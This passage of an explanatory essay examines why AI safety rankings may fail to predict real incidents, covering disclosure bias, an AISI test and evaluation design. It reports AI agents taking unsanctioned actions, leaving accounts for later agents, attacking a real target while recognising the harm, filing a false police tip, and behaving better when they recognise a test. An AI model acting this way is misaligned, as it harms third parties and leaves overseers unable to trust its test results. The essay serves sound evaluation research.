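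Public incident counts depend on who looks for incidents and who reports them. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents, finds 10 and publishes all 10, while another has 40 and publishes four. The public record would show more incidents for the first developer, although the second had twice as many.

Anthropic ran an unusually wide search, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. A company that never runs such a search has no findings to report. But Anthropic didn't always disclose incidents quickly. One of the unintended actions was a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

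Disclosure can't explain the differences within AISI's test, because AISI examined all 122 runs itself.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

The runs that produced the gap between Mythos and Sol weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort. The estimate that chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time assumes independent runs, so it doesn't hold here. AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. The results are good evidence that Mythos 5 can behave this way but weak evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere.

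### Are their models more capable and more widely used?

A weaker agent might have tried the same things and failed before anyone noticed, just as it can look safe on AgentHarm. Capability is therefore plausibly part of the explanation. METR likewise judged that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their abilities were limited.

At the same failure rate, a more widely used model will also produce more failures. In an illustrative study of teenagers' conversations about suicide attempts, Yu and colleagues found that an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of cases. But they estimated that the OpenAI model had about 20 times as many of these conversations, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A ranking by failure rate would place the two models level, although the OpenAI model would give many more inadequate answers.

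Public popularity explains less about the 2026 incidents, because they happened in tests and internal use. The number of agents a developer or tester runs, how long they run and what access they have matter more there. None of the published accounts gives comparable figures for all the leading developers, so nobody can calculate incidents per million agent tasks and compare that rate with the rankings.

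The best-supported explanation is that the rankings didn't cover the relevant behaviour, which is clear from what they tested. Disclosure and capability probably also contributed, but the evidence doesn't show how much. The incidents show that a developer near the top of a safety ranking can have serious failures, but not that its models are more dangerous than those of a developer near the bottom.

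### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness makes all of this evidence harder to interpret. A model may behave better if it recognises a test, which inflates its score. It may behave worse if it mistakes a real target for part of an exercise. In the incidents Anthropic reviewed, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. AISI isn't certain when its agents understood that their actions were real.

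Comparisons between models can be distorted when one recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose two versions of a model misbehave in 2% of the tasks they recognise as tests and 10% of the tasks they don't. The older version recognises 20% of tests, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10%, or 8.4%. The newer version recognises 80%, so its measured rate is 3.6%. The measured rate falls by more than half, although both versions still misbehave in 10% of the tasks they don't recognise as tests.

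AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), reports a pattern that fits this example. When AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because they were better trained, because they suspected a test, or for both reasons.

AISI also told Mythos 5 in some replays that the target was a real, unrelated person. This didn't lower the attack rate, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. So a belief that the target was fictional doesn't seem to fully explain the attacks, unless the model didn't believe AISI. The result also suggests that tests such as ETHICS, which measure whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, may not predict whether it will avoid wrongdoing, since Mythos 5 often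 recognised the harm when asked and still attacked.

Testers can study how test awareness affects a score by randomly varying the clues that a model is being tested. Half the runs might use obviously artificial names and files, and the other half material copied from real work, with the same task and opportunity to misbehave. If the model misbehaves equally often in both, awareness probably has little effect on the score. Comparing only the runs in which a model mentions a test gives weaker evidence, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

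### A proper test of prediction

To find out whether a leaderboard's scores predict behaviour, researchers would have to record them before collecting evidence from real use. They would also need to define in advance what counts as a failure, such as an agent changing a file it had no permission to change. Otherwise they could choose the definition that best fitted the ranking.

The evidence should come from a random sample of real work on the same model versions, and the developer shouldn't decide what to include. Reviewers shouldn't know which model did the work. Researchers should report results as rates, such as failures per 100,000 tasks, and compare models on tasks of similar difficulty with similar access. Otherwise, a model that handles only simple letters will look safer than one that manages a computer network.

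Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that AISI researchers criticised many tests for "scheming" (a model secretly working against its users' wishes) for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and controls. A useful control in a test like the one in July would be to tell half the agents explicitly not to contact outsiders. The difference between the two groups would show how much of the behaviour came from an unclear instruction.

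Researchers should then check whether the safety score predicts failures better than a capability score does. If it doesn't, the leaderboard adds nothing to the capability rankings buyers already have.

Such a study would need about 47 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 between scores and failure rates, and more if many came from the same developers. Comparing just two models would require many tasks when failures are rare. If one model fails once in 10,000 tasks and the other twice, reviewers would need to check about 235,000 tasks per model to have the same chance of detecting the difference. Automated scans could do most of the checking, with people reviewing the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest.

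Governments are well placed to run a smaller version. Many US agencies already use the same models through USAi, so GSA could record the public scores at the start of a year, collect error reports in a common format and publish the failure rates at the end. Ordinary errors in letters and summaries are frequent enough that GSA could tell within months whether the scores predict them. Catastrophic failures are too rare for this method, so for those risks regulators would still have to rely on inspections and tests designed to provoke dangerous behaviour.
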